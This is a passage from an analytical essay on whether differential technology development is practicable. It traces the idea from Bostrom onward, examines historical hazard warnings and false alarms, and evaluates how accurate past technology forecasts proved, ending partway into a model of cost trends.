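# Anticipating the effects of technologies and changing their timing: whether differential technology development is practicable

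## What differential technology development is and what it requires

Differential technology development (DTD) is a strategy for lowering the risks of new technologies by influencing the order in which they arrive. Its supporters propose speeding up protective technologies, slowing down dangerous ones, or both, so that the protective technologies are in use before the dangerous ones they guard against. Researchers at Oxford developed most of the idea with engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, although their leading example is clean energy.

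The history of medicine shows why the order in which technologies arrive might matter. European ships carried diseases to the Americas centuries before anyone had a vaccine. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come first, and he argues that the opposite order would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. The voyages could still have gone ahead. But he adds that inoculation against smallpox (deliberate infection with material from a patient, to produce immunity) is recorded in China from 1549 and may go back several centuries further. A working technique may therefore have existed before Columbus sailed, but it didn't help people in the Americas because nobody had taken it there.

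### From Bostrom's definition to "risk-sensitive innovation"

Sandberg points to an early example of the idea in the followers of Mo Zi, who developed methods of defensive warfare during China's Warring States period and taught them to cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the modern term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted bans because he thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of anything with large commercial potential. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, he wrote, but with machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. He thought people could still influence the speed of development and perhaps the sequence. He therefore proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and accelerating beneficial ones, "especially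 those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

Bostrom's main example was nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things atom by atom. He argued that defences should be in place before many independent powers can get offensive capabilities, because once many actors share a technology it is extremely hard to stop it spreading further. In biology, he wanted more research on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible.

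He also listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, among the technologies to hasten. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could shorten the gap between dangerous nanotechnology and adequate defences. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as DTD. He also points out that if it helped attackers more than defenders, it would make the situation worse. The definition has not changed since 2002, but people's guesses about what the technology would do have, so applying the definition now leads to a different policy.

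In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom responded to the objection that if a technology is feasible, somebody will build it regardless of what a particular government does. He argued that even if this is true in the long run, it still matters when the technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that research funding can affect those circumstances. The forum introduction *Differential technological development* quotes this passage.

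Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a proposal for governments, research funders, philanthropists and companies. Sandberg, one of the five authors, states their principle in his chapter: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." This is narrower than Bostrom's version. A new cancer drug is a beneficial technology, so Bostrom's wording favours hastening it, but the later principle gives no reason to do so because the drug does not make any other technology less dangerous.

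The proposal then changed in revision. The October 2022 version of *Differential technology development* presents DTD as a principle of responsible innovation, the branch of research policy that aims to get inventors and funders to consider social consequences while they can still act on them. By December 2023 the authors were calling it an "approach" and "one lens", a way to generate policy options that would still need wider scrutiny. The journal article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the idea and keeps the modest tone. The later versions are bolder in one respect, because their abstracts say "delay or halt" where the first abstract refers only to delaying risky technologies.

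The first abstract claims that DTD can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. The other two abstracts do not repeat this claim, though leaving it out does not amount to retracting it. The claim matters a good deal for whether DTD is practicable, because if late action works, nobody needs to foresee the danger decades ahead.

### Four kinds of technology

Sandbrink and his co-authors sort technologies by how they affect risk. Here, "protective technology" means any of the last three kinds in the table.

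| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing technology | Causes gradual harm, or could cause a catastrophe | Coal-fired power stations |
| Safety technology | Reduces harm by modifying the risk-increasing technology itself | Carbon capture at the power station |
| Defensive technology | Reduces the risk without modifying the technology that causes it | Encryption that quantum computers cannot break |
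| Substitute technology | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power |

The boundaries between these categories are a little vague. Sandberg classes seat belts, airbags and crumple zones as defensive technology because they leave the basic car as it was, but a crumple zone is part of the car and could just as well be called a safety technology.

The sorting is still useful because each kind needs the cooperation of different people. Carbon capture does nothing unless the owners of power stations install it. A bank can replace its encryption whether or not the people building quantum computers approve. Solar power needs customers who prefer it, and their preference depends mostly on price. So when someone proposes to "speed up protection", it helps to ask which kind they mean and who would have to adopt it.

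### Relative timing, diffusion and the protective lead

The smallpox case fits on a timeline of two lines:

```
Danger:      1492 ships cross the Atlantic --> 1500s regular traffic
Protection:            1549 inoculation on record in China --> 1796 Jenner's vaccine
```

The relative timing of two technologies is the order of, and the interval between, the dates at which they become available or widely used. Each line has at least two dates on it because of diffusion: the spread of a technology after its first working version, through copying, sale, theft or independent reinvention. The protective lead is the time by which protection is in use before the danger arrives. If D is the date of the danger and P the date at which people are using the protection, then

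lead = D − P,

and the lead is negative when protection comes late. Measured from the first crossing to Edward Jenner's vaccine, it was minus 304 years.

The result of the formula depends heavily on which dates are used. Bostrom's nanotechnology example compares the date when defences are deployed with the date when many powers have the weapon, which could be long after the first power has it. Defences that come too late to counter the first power may still be in place before the weapon spreads. For the protective technology, the date of invention is too early to use, and even the date of official adoption can be too early. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States began to put on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The armed forces resented the locks and for years were slow to implement them, and some of the codes may have been all zeros.

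Suppose a quantum computer able to break today's encryption is due in year 12, but most organisations will not have switched to a resistant replacement until year 14, two years too late. Bringing the switch forward by three years would put it one year ahead of the computer, and so would delaying the computer by three years. A general boost to computing research that brought both forward by three years would still leave the switch two years behind. The difference between when a technology arrives with an intervention and when it would have arrived without it is called the counterfactual shift. Differential technology development requires a shift in one technology that the other does not match.

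### The argument, premise by premise

The practical case for DTD has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The order in which two technologies arrive affects risk.
2. Someone can anticipate the relevant effects, or identify them once they have begun.
3. Someone can change the relative timing of the two technologies.
4. So changing their relative timing can lower risk.

The first premise, that the order in which technologies arrive matters, is the least controversial. Besides the direct protection that one technology may give against another, Sandberg lists ways in which coming first has lasting effects: the early technology attracts investment, sets standards, gains users and shapes the regulations that apply to later ones. It is harder to say which order is better. Sandberg suggests that if space rockets had preceded nuclear weapons, there might have been settlements off the planet by the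 time a nuclear war could threaten everyone on it. But long-range missiles would also have been available as soon as the first nuclear warhead was built. He claims only "some possibility" of a benefit, which seems about right.

The second premise covers both anticipating an effect before it occurs and identifying it once it has begun. Identification is easier, but it comes later, when the technology may be hard to steer (the Collingridge dilemma). Nielsen thinks it is often reasonably clear whether an existing technology raises or lowers risk, and he gives flame-retardant building materials as a clear case of DTD. He thinks the answer is often very complicated for the long-run effects of new technologies, which are the cases for which Bostrom coined the term.

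The third premise can hold even if no technology can be prevented forever. Bostrom conjectures that all important capabilities will eventually be obtained as long as research continues, but this leaves their order open. Changing the timing still requires someone with enough influence to do so. Sandbrink and colleagues concede, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, that delay may be difficult unless a single actor or "a handful of coordinating actors" leads progress on the technology.

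Overall, they judge the second and third premises to be "sometimes viable". This does not show that DTD can ever work, because both premises must hold for the same pair of technologies while there is still time to act. If people could foresee the effects of one technology but not alter its timing, and alter the timing of another but not foresee its effects, both premises would be "sometimes viable" and DTD would still never work.

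The sea voyages support the first premise about as well as any example could, but they don't support the second. No European in 1491 knew that the peoples of the Americas existed, let alone that they lacked immunity to smallpox. Quantum-resistant encryption, which Sandberg calls a clear example of DTD, supports the second premise much better. Its developers know what the danger is and why current encryption will fail, and they can work on the replacement without anyone else's permission. Whether DTD is practicable therefore has to be judged case by case, by checking whether people had both foresight and influence early enough.

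### Order, gradualness and distance from now

People have different reasons for wanting a technology to come later. The forum essay *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes three that often occur together.

Someone who cares about the order in which technologies arrive wants a risky technology to come after a particular development that makes it safer. A commenter on the essay gives the example of benchtop DNA printers, which would ideally become cheap only after good methods exist for screening what customers print. On this view, whether the printers arrive in five years or fifty matters only if it changes the chance that screening comes first.

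A technology develops gradually when it advances in many small steps, which give people more warnings and more time to work on the risks once they have a fair idea of what the mature technology will look like. The commenter's example is the release of gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. It would be better to watch a few of them for a good while before releasing many. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models this kind of slowness mathematically. In its main model, a regulator limits how fast a technology scales up in order to learn whether it is harmful. This model deliberately leaves out the extra time that slowness gives for countermeasures. In an extension, waiting also helps with mitigation, because a harmful technology can become harmless at some rate, which stays the same or falls as the technology's scale increases.

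Wanting distance from now means wanting more time in general, because norms, laws and safety research may all improve over the years, including in ways that nobody has yet thought of. The commenter's example is human germline editing, which makes changes that children inherit. Scientists have asked for a society-wide conversation before anyone uses it. Distance is a less targeted form of protection than order, but it does not depend on a single development arriving on schedule. In a current AI example, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes.

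Strictly speaking, only changing the order in which technologies arrive counts as differential technology development. Slowing or delaying a technology can help, since protection against it is then more likely to be in place when it arrives, but this isn't guaranteed. A pause on all AI research would delay superintelligence, but if it also stopped the safety work that was supposed to come first, that work would be no further ahead at the end of the pause than at the beginning.

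## What has to be foreseen, and when it can be

Foreseeing what a technology will do, as the second premise of the argument for DTD requires, involves at least six questions, and a person can answer one of them correctly and still be badly wrong about the next:

1. Possibility: can anyone build it?
2. Date: when will it arrive?
3. Use: what will people do with it?
4. Consequences: what will follow from that use?
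5. Net effect: will it do more harm than good?
6. Remedy: would another technology reduce the harm?

*Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) uses an older description of anticipation as "doubly fictional", because neither the technology nor its effects exist yet. The description fits a technology's use and consequences well, since both depend on what people choose to do. But whether a technology is possible depends largely on physics and engineering, and people have sometimes judged this correctly very early. Sandberg's examples include Leonardo da Vinci, who envisioned flight by airscrew centuries before helicopters existed, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who described medical uses of genetic engineering in 1923, thirty years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

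Knowing that a technology is possible does little to help predict when it will be built. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had finished most of his device by 1991. Sandberg notes that craftsmen of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts accurately enough. So even someone who understood the engineering perfectly could not have predicted from it when the machine would be built.

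### Which answers DTD needs

Anyone using differential technology development has to judge whether a technology would do more harm than good, what would protect against the harm, and roughly which of the two would arrive first without intervention. Without the first two judgements, nobody knows what to speed up or slow down. The order matters because there is no need to intervene if the protection would come first anyway.

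An exact date is often unnecessary, because the protective lead, D − P, depends only on the gap between two dates. Suppose a defence would take 5 to 10 years to put into use, and the danger is 15 to 40 years away. Although this forecast of the danger is very vague, the defence would still come first if work started now. If the danger were 8 to 20 years away, the two ranges would overlap and a better forecast would be worth having. Researchers have scored old forecasts to study whether such a forecast is possible.

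People can sometimes know the order in which two technologies will arrive without knowing either date. In 1714, 189 years before the Wright brothers flew, Emanuel Swedenborg observed that heavier-than-air flying machines would need motors with enough force for their weight, so the engine had to come before the aeroplane. Nobody could have reversed that order, so knowing it did not by itself make DTD possible. But someone worried about bombing from the air could have waited for light engines as the signal to start working on defences. The developers of quantum-resistant encryption are in a better position, because they can do the work without knowing when a powerful quantum computer will arrive.

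How much people need to know about a technology's net effect depends on the intervention. To justify slowing a technology down, its critics have to argue that the harm outweighs the benefits people would lose. Someone who wants to speed up protection only has to show that it reduces a particular harm at a reasonable cost. Sandberg observes that people often disagree about a technology's consequences and overall value, but less often about what would make it safer. For example, enthusiasts and opponents of the car can both support seat belts.

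Supporters of a protective technology also have to foresee its net effect, so before speeding it up they have to ask the same questions about it that they asked about the danger. Refiners added MTBE to petrol as a substitute for lead, for example, and it contaminated groundwater. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of histories of hazards, most of which governments dealt with late, has a chapter on MTBE.

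### Dangers that follow from a defining feature

Sandberg suggests that useful anticipation is easier when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly or under control. His chapter draws partly on his paper with Sandbrink and colleagues.

Nuclear weapons are one of his examples of a defining feature. Splitting a nucleus of uranium-235 releases about 200 million electronvolts. A molecule of TNT, which weighs about the same, releases about 10 electronvolts when it explodes. Anyone who knew that a nuclear chain reaction was possible could therefore infer, without building anything, that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a chemical one. Clever design could not remove this danger, because the energy was the reason for building the weapon.

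The same reasoning applies to experiments that make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible. The researchers are trying to produce the dangerous property, so the risks of accident and misuse are visible in the experiment's proposal. Mirror bacteria, which scientists might one day build from mirror images of life's usual molecules, are another, newer case. The dangerous property can also point to a remedy. For the transmissibility experiments, Sandberg suggests boosting universal vaccines against the whole class of pathogens under study and building weak points into the modified strains.

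But a technology's defining feature mostly helps predict its direct physical effects. Sandberg himself calls the effects of nuclear weapons on international conflict and existential risk "far less predictable" than their use as weapons. A physicist could have calculated the size of the explosion, but not whether the bomb would make war between great powers more or less likely.

Hiram Maxim got this kind of question wrong about the machine gun, which he invented. When Havelock Ellis asked him whether the gun would make war more terrible, Maxim answered, "No, it will make war impossible." His mistake was about consequences, not possibility or use, since he knew how fast the gun fired and what that would do to soldiers. He expected governments to respond by giving up war, so he was also wrong about the net effect. Someone who shared his belief would have seen little reason to work on protection.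 Sandberg notes that people have made numerous versions of the same claim about other weapons.

A feature can also be well known long before people understand why it is dangerous. Many industrial chemicals are very stable, which is often why they are useful. Stability also allows some of them to accumulate in animals' fatty tissue at many times the concentration in their surroundings, and at still higher concentrations in predators. In her preface to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the agency's director, Jacqueline McGlade, listed the long-lasting and wide-ranging effects of stable chemicals among the things that had become clearer over the previous decade. Chemists already knew about the stability, but to foresee the harm, someone also had to know what happens to such substances in a food chain or, for ozone-depleting chemicals, in the upper atmosphere.

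The Soviet officials who assessed Pyotr Ufimtsev's work made a more basic mistake, because they failed to see what it could be used for. In the 1960s Ufimtsev studied how surfaces scatter radar waves and how to make surfaces that do not reflect them. By Sandberg's account, he was told that the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors saw no reason to keep it out of the open literature. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. Hiding aircraft from radar is an obvious aim for an air force, and spotting military uses was the censors' job. In the officials' defence, the work was theoretical, and it became dangerous to the Soviet Union only when someone else used it to design aircraft.

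Sandberg asks what hope there is of judging new technologies if even Cold War censors could miss this. He answers that an unreliable judgement can still be right in the obvious cases: solar power is roughly positive, and a new long-lived environmental toxin is roughly negative. That seems fair, but many technologies are not obvious cases. He also says that the net effects of the internet, encryption and human enhancement remain unsettled or deeply contested, although people have been using the first two for decades.

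### Progress in small steps

When a technology improves gradually, people can see its harms on a small scale in early versions, and the trend gives some idea of how large they will become. Sandberg's example is the falling cost of sequencing DNA and of amplifying it (copying a small sample until there is enough to read). People leave their DNA on cups and door handles, but when reading a genome cost millions of dollars, hardly anyone had to worry that a stranger would read theirs. If the cost keeps falling exponentially, keeping one's genome private will eventually be close to impossible, even without a new invention. Sandberg similarly argues that scaling up what earlier language software could do, as large language models have, would very foreseeably allow new forms of scams and disinformation.

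The weak point is the assumption that the trend will continue. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) describes irregular progress, in which the frontier (the best capability available) can stand still for a time before advancing again. It advises companies to track the frontier separately from typical commercial products and to record the time since the last substantial advance. A company that watched only typical products could be late to notice a jump.

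Sequencing costs also fell unevenly, dropping abruptly from about 2008 as laboratories moved to a new generation of machines. Someone extrapolating from earlier years would have been wrong about when sequencing would become cheap, but right about how it would be used and about the threat to privacy.

Whether an error of this kind matters depends on how much time there is to spare. Suppose a trend puts the danger ten years away and the protection will take eight years, so that it is expected to be ready two years early. If a jump brings the danger forward to year five, the protection will be three years late. Where progress is irregular, it may therefore be better to keep some protective capacity ready than to time its arrival from a trend. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* describes how a company can compare the cost of staying ready with the probability and value of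 a future opportunity. The same comparison works for dangers, although the probability is likely to be harder to estimate.

### Slow or uneven spread

Cars spread over decades and reached some places long before others, so people could see what crashes did to drivers and passengers before most cars were built. Engineers responded with seat belts, safety glass and airbags. This is identification rather than anticipation, because nobody had to foresee the injuries. A great many people died before the protection was in use, so the protective lead was negative. A society can survive learning about car crashes this way, but it might not survive the first engineered pandemic.

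Car crashes are also unusually easy to learn from, since the injury is immediate and its cause is usually plain. Asbestos diseases took so long to appear after first exposure that "'pipelines' of unstoppable consequences" were in place before anyone could have stopped further exposure, as Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then the agency's director, wrote in his preface to its 2001 volume. He dated the first clear and credible warning to 1898, and expected many thousands of Europeans to die over the next 50 years from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos dust causes.

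Slow spread therefore helps only if the harm appears before many more people are exposed. If the number of people exposed doubles every ten years and the resulting disease takes thirty years to appear, eight times as many people will be exposed by the time the first victims fall ill.

Someone also has to look for the harm. Leaded petrol took hold in the United States before spreading to the rest of the world, so other countries could in principle have learned from the American experience. But in their chapter on lead for the agency's 2013 volume, Herbert Needleman and David Gee found that scientists did virtually no independent research for several decades, and that industry and the researchers it sponsored were the main source of information. Industry described the amounts of lead in people's bodies as normal, but in the 1960s and 1970s independent scientists showed that they were hundreds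 of times higher than before the industrial revolution.

Even careful observers can miss a harm they believe to be impossible. In Japan, the chemical company Chisso released methylmercury into Minamata Bay, which poisoned people who ate the fish. Officials identified the disease in 1956, but experts at first missed the injuries to unborn children because the medical consensus was that methylmercury could not cross the placenta.

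### How often a warning came first

The European Environment Agency's two volumes contain 34 case studies. For the 2001 volume, the agency asked specialists to date the earliest warnings about each hazard and trace what people did with the information. The first reports of radiation injuries came in 1896, a year after the discovery of X-rays, and the first warning about ozone-depleting chemicals came in 1974. In the agency's *More or less precaution?*, Gee counts only five of the 34 cases as describing precautionary action, including the European ban on hormones in cattle feed and France's 1984 ban on TBT, a chemical in ship paint. He writes of a "decades-long delay" between warnings and action. With smoking and lung cancer, more than 40 years of research and public debate passed before governments applied what was known.

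It is a little uncertain which cases belong in the count. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe all the cases in the 2001 volume as ones where warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. But Gee counts the French TBT ban, which comes from that volume, as precautionary. The descriptions may differ because one case history can include some governments that acted slowly and others that acted quickly.

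A bigger limitation is that many of the warnings were reports of injuries from technologies already in use. They show that people can often identify a harm soon after it begins, but for a technology that does not exist yet, DTD needs people to predict the harm before it occurs. An early warning may also cover only part of the harm. The 1898 warning about asbestos concerned lung damage in people who worked with the dust, and the warnings about cancer came later. A government that fully believed the first warning would still have underestimated the danger, though it would have had a good reason to reduce exposure.

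The agency also chose its cases with hindsight. Most were hazards that turned out to be real, and a historian can nearly always find someone who warned of a real hazard. A regulator at the time faces many warnings and does not know which are sound. To judge how useful warnings are, one also has to count those that turned out to be wrong.

### Counting the false alarms

The 2001 volume's editors asked industry representatives for cases in which governments had taken precautions that proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts, and compiled a list of 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if authorities had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95% on the scale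 they used) that the activity did not pose that risk.

| Verdict | Number of the 88 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | About a third | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or in dispute | About another third | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulator acted, critics defined the risk too narrowly, or action traded one risk for another | About 25 together | The MMR vaccine and autism |
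| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the 1976 swine flu in the United States, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. The harm was mainly economic, though the action against swine flu caused some deaths. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid warranted precautions.

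This conclusion is stronger than the count supports. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the criteria in an earlier publication of the same review could classify even non-existent risks as "real". For example, he said the review treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and treated claimed statistical associations as known causes. A review with such criteria would find few false positives even if there were many. The objection has less force where there is evidence of actual harm. Hansen and Tickner classify acid rain as real because a US government programme found damage to sensitive high-altitude forests.

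The number of false positives also depends heavily on the roughly 29 undecided cases. If all of them turned out to be harmless, which is an extreme assumption, the number would rise from 4 to about 33, more than a third of the list.

The review's definition of a false positive is also too narrow for DTD, because it covers only warnings that regulators acted on. It therefore excludes the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. That is reasonable in a study of over-regulation, but a study of foresight should count the claim as a false and harmful warning. The review does undermine critics who cite long lists of supposed false alarms, since most of the 88 were not clearly false. But nobody compiled the list as a representative sample of warnings, so a regulator cannot use it to estimate how likely the next warning is to be right.

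### Whether foresight or response failed

Leaded petrol is the clearest case of a failure to respond to a foreseen harm. At a one-day meeting on the fuel in the United States in 1925, many experts warned of its likely effects on health. An equally effective alcohol additive already existed, and experts had judged it cleaner. The questions about net effect and remedy therefore had good answers, but American industry chose lead anyway. At the peak in the mid-1970s, leaded petrol released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the United States and Europe. It took until 2012 for nearly all countries to phase it out.

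Jiménez Beltrán likewise thought that, across the 2001 cases, the absence of political will seemed to matter even more than the availability of trusted information. Gee later gave knowledge a larger role. He lists seven barriers to timely action and attributes three, including corporate opposition and short-term thinking, mainly to political and economic power. The other four mainly concern the use of knowledge in policy. One is the tension between the strong evidence scientists want before accepting a cause and the weaker evidence that would justify a timely precaution.

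Andrews points out in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that legislators and administrators are often unwilling to act without evidence of harm. Where that is the rule, a correct prediction is not enough to prompt action. Gee's examples of fast action fit this pattern. Regulators acted promptly on the drug DES, the industrial chemical vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP once they had between four and seven cases of rare cancers or reduced sperm counts. Waiting for the first cases works tolerably well for a pesticide, but a pathogen could spread widely before anyone had finished studying them.

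In the agency's cases, people seem to have failed to act on harms more often than they failed to foresee them, though this is partly because of how the agency chose the cases. It would be a mistake to apply this finding to technologies that nobody has built yet, because they have caused no injuries to report and the questions about their use and consequences are much harder.

Some of the ignorance was also avoidable. Gee reports that over two decades the European Union devoted only about 3% of its €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology to their potential hazards. The US Department of Agriculture spent $1.8 billion on biotechnology research between 1992 and 2002, about 1% of it on risks. *Do not only apply precaution afterwards*, from the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, recommends that funders pay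 for critical counter-research and require researchers to look for risks. NanoNext, a Dutch nanotechnology programme, made risk assessment compulsory, so researchers looked for hazards while others in the programme were still developing the applications.

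## How accurate technology forecasts have been

Researchers have scored many forecasts of what engineers would be able to build and when, but far fewer forecasts of a technology's social effects. In the main studies, the success rate of long-range forecasts ranges from 14% to 89%. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers defined success.

### Forecasts of what would exist

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate the list. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts independently graded each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true,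 to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45% met that standard. Cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, lasers, and satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best-rated forecasts. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

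Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser finds such confidence hard to imagine, given how radical some of the forecasts are, but he concludes that they had it. His evidence is a shorter list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they suggested even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Those odds allow a probability as high as 83%, so they must have thought the main 100 even more likely.

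The panel's ratings varied widely by field. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, but in no other field were more than 50% right. Albright suggested that in 1967 computers and communication already had long trends of rising capability and falling cost, which forecasters could extend. The ratings also depended on who did the grading. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, wondered why the panel's figure was so low and went through the list himself. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close, so a grader who accepted near misses could have reported that nearly three quarters of the forecasts were right.

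Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much higher figure than Albright. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1, with at least four scoring each one. A statement counted as entirely true if someone in any technologically developed country had built and qualified a complete system, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Statements about information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for physical technologies such as guns and vehicles. Kott and Perconti also counted 72 of the 81 statements, or 89%, as pointing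 to a promising direction for research.

These scores are less reassuring than they look. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess. They also cut the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". Cutting the caveats may have lowered the average score, but it also makes it impossible to tell whether the forecasters were as unsure as they should have been. The sources sometimes disagreed too, so someone planning in 2000 would have had to choose between them. For example, the novel has an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while a Brookings Institution book predicts that neither ground nor air platforms will have such guns.

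Kott and Perconti excluded nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, where developing protective technologies first would be most valuable.

### Forecasts of when

A forecast that is right about a capability but wrong about its date may not help in judging which of two technologies will come first. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years out. By this rule, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for 11 years or more. Experts' forecasts were the most likely to predict events that did happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when.

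The gap between 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76% looks enormous, but the two rules measure different things. Suppose that someone predicted in 1990 that a weapon would exist in 2020:

| The weapon first works in | "It exists by 2020" | "Within 30% of the horizon" (2011 to 2029) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Success | Failure |
| 2015 | Success | Success |
| 2025 | Failure | Success |

If a weapon works in 2005, a forecaster who predicted it is scored as correct about the capability, but a defence timed for 2020 arrives 15 years after the weapon.

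Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30% rule to forecasts at least ten years ahead from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, mostly by governments and international bodies. Of the 128 technology forecasts she could check, 47 (37%) succeeded. Across all subjects, the success rate hardly changed with the horizon: 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years, and 36% beyond that. The rule allows larger errors at longer horizons, up to nine years for a 30-year forecast, so these rates do not show that distant dates are as easy to predict as near ones. Fye and colleagues, however, found that success fell steeply with the horizon under the same rule. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the two studies scored different forecasts, since less than a third of Mullins's were about technology.

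Mullins also compared forecasting methods. Quantitative trend analysis succeeded in 38 of 80 cases (48%), and asking experts succeeded in 10 of 61 (16%). She estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method beat guessing. Her test doesn't support this, because it could only detect methods that were clearly worse than guessing. The experts' success rate was below the guessing rate, though the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

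The comparison between trend analysis and expert forecasts is also less reliable than it seems. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, while about half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations document on urban and rural populations. Populations change slowly, and many of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born, so trend analysis may have done better partly because its subject was easier to forecast.

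### Problems with scoring old forecasts

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, hoping to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that he learned little from Mullins's study or the earlier ones. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicts that by 2000 automation will have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess computer would qualify, or a program that can only pass IQ tests. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is specific enough to score.

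Few forecasters stated how confident they were. A forecaster whose predictions came true half the time did well if she gave each a 50% chance, but very badly if she gave each 90%. Forecasts also usually lack a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time, to show which ones were easy. Muehlhauser does not find Mullins's random guess a convincing substitute.

Researchers can score only the forecasts they manage to check. Mullins managed to check 435 of the 761 that were specific enough to score. An earlier and larger project by her group checked 1,055 of 2,092, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Nobody knows whether the rest were more or less accurate. Such studies also omit writers, some of them famous, who avoid checkable statements altogether. Dan Luu, who scored the records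 of well-known futurists, put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3% but found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague for a percentage.

The most serious omission from Kott and Perconti's study is technologies that nobody predicted, which they say studies of this kind generally don't count. A list of ten correct forecasts scores 100% even if it leaves out the most important invention. Kott and Perconti warn that a country could suffer a "catastrophic surprise" from a technology that was not forecast. For someone trying to put protection in place before a dangerous technology arrives, a danger that nobody predicted is worse than several false alarms.

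Scoring forecasts on accuracy can also penalise useful warnings. If a government reads a forecast that terrorists will have a certain weapon within ten years and stops them from getting it, a later researcher will count the forecast as wrong. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) therefore argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. This is reasonable, although a bad forecaster could use the same argument to excuse mistakes.

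### Forecasts from cost trends

When a technology has a long record of prices, a forecaster can extend the trend and estimate how wrong the result is likely to be. Two common rules are the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If Wright's law holds, buying a technology early may make it cheaper by increasing production.

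Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared rules for forecasting technological progress on historical data. According to their abstract, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases these two rules err in the same direction and by a similar amount. They are therefore not independent checks on each other.

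Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how the error should grow with the horizon. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, and μ is the drift, the average change in y per year. The drift is negative when the cost is falling. The last term, n(t), is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks do not fade in this model. If a shortage pushes the cost up this year, next year's fall starts from the higher level.

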